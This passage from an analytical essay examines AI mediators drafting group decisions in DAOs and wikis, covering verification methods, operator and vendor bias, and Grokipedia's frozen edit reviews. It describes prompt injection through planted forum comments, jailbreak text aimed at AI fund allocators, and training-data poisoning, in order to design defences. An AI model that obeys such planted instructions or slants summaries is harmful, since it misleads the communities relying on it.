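Publishing everything still wouldn't show why the model wrote one sentence rather than another. Tessler and colleagues observe that language models can handle very varied opinions because they don't follow fixed rules, but that this also makes their output hard to predict and can undermine its legitimacy. In the Habermas Machine, anyone who had the rankings could recount the election by hand, because the Schulze method is a fixed rule, but nobody could reproduce the drafts or the predicted rankings that way, because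 they come from language models.

Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much. Parent argues that it will give the explanation a person would most likely give, which has nothing to do with how it produced the text. Members can still check the claims in the explanation. For example, if the model writes that it left out the deadline because only two people wanted one, members can count how many people did.

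Checking an AI summary against the responses gets harder as the number of responses grows. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines a state consultation on healthcare that receives 15,000 responses in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Many Spanish speakers write about care for undocumented residents, but the AI summary puts this under "access and affordability". It also presents a split between supporters of rural clinics and supporters of urban hospitals as broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Neither the participants nor the organisers can easily detect these errors. Publishing the AI's instructions wouldn't change that, because somebody would still have to read the responses.

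### Public code and page histories

Members of DAOs and wikis expect to be able to inspect how a decision came about, but they inspect different things. In a DAO, the code that moves the money is public and gives the same result each time it runs on the same inputs, so a reviewer could simulate the eight function calls in Uniswap's UNIfication proposal. A mediator with secret instructions breaks this norm, as a contract with secret code would. Even with public instructions, a second run may produce a different draft, so a member whose rerun adds a deadline hasn't shown that the operator cheated.

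On Wikipedia, a page's history lists every edit with its author and date, and the arguments are on the talk page. Editors can't inspect each other's reasoning any more than they can inspect a model's, but they can question whoever made a change and undo it. A mediator's draft would appear in the history as a single edit by whoever posted it. The history wouldn't include the rejected drafts or the comments the model ignored, and the editor who posted the text might not be able to explain it.

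Technical proof of what the mediator did would be more useful to a DAO than to a wiki, because DAO members want to verify a computation, while wiki editors want a person they can argue with.

### What a technical proof can show

Blockchain developers have several ways to check a computation without trusting the person who ran it. Xia and colleagues list cryptographic proofs, fraud proofs and hardware attestations:

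| Evidence | How it works | What members still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The operator publishes a mathematical certificate, which anyone can check without repeating the computation | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Fraud proof | The result stands unless somebody shows an error within a set period | That somebody with access to the model and its inputs will check in time |
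| Hardware attestation | A protected area of a chip signs a record of which program it ran | The chip's manufacturer |

For a mediator, the evidence would have to support a claim of this form:

text = model(instructions, opinions, random seed)

The random seed is a number that fixes the model's random choices, so the same inputs give the same text. If the claim is true, the operator didn't swap in a cheaper model, change the published instructions or rewrite the draft by hand.

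A mediator's text can be very unfair even if the operator can prove that the model followed its instructions. The operator could have instructed the model to favour one contractor. The operator could also leave out twenty hostile comments, and the proof would still be valid for the rest. To prevent such omissions, the DAO could publish the full list of opinions before the model runs, so that members can check that theirs are on it.

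A less obvious way for the operator to cheat is to run the mediator many times with different seeds and publish only the draft they like best. If one draft in twenty suits the operator, 50 runs have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of producing at least one such draft, and it would come with a valid proof. The DAO could stop this by allowing only one run and taking the seed from something the operator can't predict, such as a future block on the blockchain.

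Large models are also difficult to verify. Xia and colleagues note that the software acting on blockchains has become more capable and less verifiable as it has developed from rule-based bots to language models. According to them, developers can formally verify a rule-based bot, but current proof systems can't do this for a model with 13 billion parameters. The Habermas Machine's drafting model had 70 billion parameters. Secure hardware is probably more practical for now, but only if the DAO can run the model itself or the vendor agrees to supply attestation.

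### Who could steer the text

A mediator's wording can be biased without anyone intending it, but several people could also bias it on purpose. The operator has the most direct control. An operator who added "prefer solutions that keep the current contractor" to the mediator's instructions could influence every draft, while members would see only a series of reasonable compromises.

The vendor that supplies the model can change the mediator's drafts without touching its instructions. Weinberg warns that private platforms can change how their software behaves without their users' consent. If a DAO tests its mediator for wording bias in March and the vendor updates the model in April, the results may no longer apply, even if the vendor meant no harm. The DAO can keep using the same model version and repeat its tests before switching, though vendors eventually retire old versions. Weinberg recommends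 open-source platforms, which outsiders can audit and which don't depend on one company's commercial decisions. An open-source platform helps less if it still sends members' opinions to a company's private model.

Members can steer the mediator through the opinions they submit. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. The machine does not take into account how strongly people feel, but they can still misreport what they want. Tessler and colleagues call for red teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

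Opening extra accounts may be easier than working out which lie to tell. A chatbot can write the false opinions in different styles, so a search for copied text may not find them.

Anyone whose writing reaches the model can also try to slip in text that the model will treat as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Vitalik Buterin warned in September 2025 that if an AI allocates funding, people will put a jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its rules) plus "gimme all the money" in as many places as they can (ForkLog, *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*). He preferred "info finance", an approach that relies on markets.

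A mediator is a less tempting target than a model that pays people directly, because members still have to approve the text. But an attack on a mediator could be harder to notice, since it might not involve a request for money. An attacker could use a forum comment, or a document it links to, to instruct the model to describe one side's plan as the common position. Parent mentions a slower method, in which propaganda gets into the data that companies use to train their models.

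A common defence against prompt injection is to tell the model to treat everything members write as material and never as instructions. A mediator can't follow this rule strictly, because critique rounds exist to let members ask for changes. "Add a deadline" is a legitimate request and "ignore the other comments" isn't, but both are instructions. The operator has to rely on a model to tell them apart, and it may be the same model the attacker is trying to fool.

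Zaghouani's proposed test, which removes a comment and regenerates the text, could help find such attacks. If deleting one comment out of twelve changes the draft a lot, somebody should read that comment closely. It may contain a planted instruction, or it may be the only one that mentions a serious problem. The test could miss an instruction that an attacker put in several comments.

### Grokipedia, where the model has the last word

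Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles, and readers can only suggest changes. Grokipedia is a useful extreme case because one company controls the drafting, the decisions and the records. Grok isn't acting as a mediator, though, since it doesn't draft from a group's opinions and no group approves the text.

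Readers submit suggestions through a form. Each one is marked "in review" until Grok approves or rejects it, and every article has a public log of the results. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, which found that by early 2026 Grok itself had made more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of people's. In one case, it suggested adding Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's refusal to talk to a Fox News host to the article about her, then rejected the idea as a minor personal conflict.

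It's unclear how much Musk can influence Grok's rulings on Grokipedia. CJR cites a New York Times analysis which found that he had manipulated the Grok chatbot's answers in individual cases, but those cases did not involve its Grokipedia rulings.

Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits in April 2026, and xAI didn't announce it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. They also submitted a plain fact, SpaceX's stock market listing in June, and Grok didn't process it. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. One frequent contributor wrote that a person he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint but couldn't tell him when reviews would resume.

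The public log was unreliable too. After an apparent mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March, many edits that the log had listed as accepted appeared as "rejected", with a message that the site couldn't find the passage. This happened to nine of the ten edits that readers had suggested to the article on the actress Prunella Scales in the launch week, although the article still seemed to include their changes. The cause looks like a software fault rather than a cover-up. DiResta and Robertson could detect the altered entries because the Tow Center had kept a copy of the earlier log.

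Reviews resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report, says Grok is again checking articles and processing readers' suggestions. A Chinese report, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), adds that the new version of the site has a redesigned page for following edits live. An earlier one had stopped working by March.

In November, the journalist Adair (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Grokipedia shows readers' requests and whether they succeed, but is less transparent than Wikipedia, which records every change. He found 32 errors in its article about him, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". Another article merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. He also thinks Grokipedia adds details and context that Wikipedia often lacks, and that Wikipedia's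 editors could use AI to find such material.

Grokipedia's main weakness as a way of making decisions is that a reader who finds a slanted sentence can only send a suggestion to Grok, the model that wrote it, and during the freeze even Grok wasn't reviewing suggestions. Better articles would not fix this. On Wikipedia, the reader can argue with the editor who wrote the sentence and bring in other people. DiResta and Robertson quote an analysis in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that credits Wikipedia's openness with making bias "visible and contestable".

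### Should the model be part of the decision?

Parent would keep generative AI out of decision-making, mainly to hold people accountable. When an opaque system shapes a decision, the people in charge can blame the system, which makes it an "accountability sink". Parent thinks having a person check the output doesn't solve this, because checking takes as much effort as doing the research, and the model writes faster than anyone can check. The checker then takes the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching, while the person who chose the system usually escapes it. Parent adds that people come to trust shared rules by helping to make them, so even a perfect consensus from a machine would lack that participation.

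Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that AI can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of comments and keep discussions civil, at a much lower cost per person than human facilitators. They believe a model can do this without reaching conclusions on people's behalf, and they want models kept separate from formal decisions.

Parent accepts AI in public deliberation as long as participants understand its limits, but objects when a model decides or advises the decision-makers out of public view. Enríquez and colleagues don't want models to decide either. They disagree with Parent about whether writing the summary or the draft is already part of deciding. They treat it as support, but a model can't summarise thousands of comments without choosing what to leave out.

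A mediator's influence also depends on how much chance members have to change or replace its draft. A DAO's mediator is mostly helping members if it posts a draft two weeks before the vote and they can propose others. But when it delivers the only draft the evening before a deadline, it has settled most of the details, even though members still vote.

Openness wouldn't remove the problem. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works. For example, a mediator might have a public instruction to favour the largest token holder. Everybody would know it was biased, but the small holders might still lack the votes to replace it.

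Keeping models out also has drawbacks. Weinberg reports that AI helped Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. He thinks a city government could not have done this before. Without the model, officials might have read only a fraction of the responses.

Parent's alternative is a public map of the questions, proposals and arguments in a debate, which AI would help people understand and add to. Such maps have worked best for medium-sized groups in a meeting, with one person drawing the map as the others talk. When participants did their own mapping at different times, some ignored the conventions and others filled the map with side issues. People on DAO forums and talk pages also contribute at different times, so they would probably have the same problems.

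Parent's argument about accountability is most convincing for decisions a group can't reverse, such as a large payment from a DAO's treasury. It is weaker for a compromise on a talk page, where an editor must post the text under their own username and others can reject it.

### Which checks would help?

Publishing the mediator's instructions and logs takes little effort and makes most other checks easier. A useful log would include the model version, the settings, the opinions, all the drafts and the predicted rankings, so that members could see which drafts lost and why. Given what happened with Grokipedia, a community should keep its own copy of the log and decide in advance who takes over if the mediator stops working. If members gave their opinions in private, the public version would have to leave out their names, though people in a small group might still be identifiable.

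Publishing the instructions early could help people who want to exploit them. A DAO could first publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the instructions, and then reveal the instructions after everyone has submitted an opinion but before the vote. If the operator changed even one word in between, the hash would no longer match.

Members could also correct their predicted rankings, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system ask a question when its prediction of what a member wants is uncertain. Checking a ranking of 16 drafts is tedious, so the system might show each person only their predicted favourite and least favourite. Many people still wouldn't check, judging by how few Habermolt users revised their opinions. Some members would make dishonest corrections, but they would gain no more influence than by misreporting on an ordinary ranked ballot.

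When there are too many comments for anyone to read, Weinberg recommends that organisers show participants how the system categorised their contributions and ask them to correct the summary before it goes to the decision-makers. Organisers could also compare a random sample of comments with the summary. If the summary misrepresents 50 of 1,000 comments, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50. If it misrepresents only five, perhaps all from one small minority, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread errors, but people with rare views need to check how the summary treats them.

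A second model could help check the mediator. Tessler and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found more flaws in summaries when an AI assisted them. But a model with the same tendencies as the mediator might miss the same omissions.

Tessler and colleagues suggest merging opinions in stages for large groups, which would divide up the reading needed to check the mediator. With 1,000 people at tables of ten, the mediator would merge each table's opinions into a statement, then merge the statements ten at a time until one was left. The opinions would total 65,000 words if they averaged 65 words each, as in the Habermas Machine experiments. A member who checked only the steps that involved their own opinion would read ten opinions and twenty statements, or about 3,200 words if the statements averaged 126 words, as the machine's did in the comparison with human mediators.

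The procedure could distort the result, however. If every merger followed a simple majority, six of the ten people at a table could decide its statement, six such tables could decide the statement for their group of ten, and six such groups could decide the final text. The outcome could then rest on 216 people out of 1,000 (6 × 6 × 6). Assigning people to tables at random would make this very unlikely, but it wouldn't help a minority of 20 per cent. They would have about two people at a typical table, and their view could be lost at the first stage. Each statement would need to go into the next merger with the main objections to it. Tessler and colleagues present the procedure as an idea that still needs testing.

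Somebody should also answer for the final text. On Wikipedia this would be the editor who posts it, and in a DAO the member who submits the proposal. To avoid making this person a scapegoat, the community has to give them enough time to check the text and the power to refuse it. A volunteer with ten minutes to approve a summary of 15,000 comments can't check it properly but would still be blamed for its errors. The record should also name whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions, because the volunteer had no control over those choices.

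Appeals should go to people, not back to the model. Wikipedia editors can already challenge a close, and they could use the same procedure if a closer had relied on a misleading AI summary. In a DAO, the appeal has to come before the funds are transferred. Uniswap's two-day delay between a successful vote and the transfer leaves little time to compare a long text with hundreds of comments. A DAO could instead set aside a week for objections before the vote and let a few randomly chosen members decide whether the draft misrepresents anybody. To discourage appeals meant only to cause delay, it could ask objectors to quote the sentence they object to and the comment it misrepresents. If the draft left out their view, quoting the comment would be enough.
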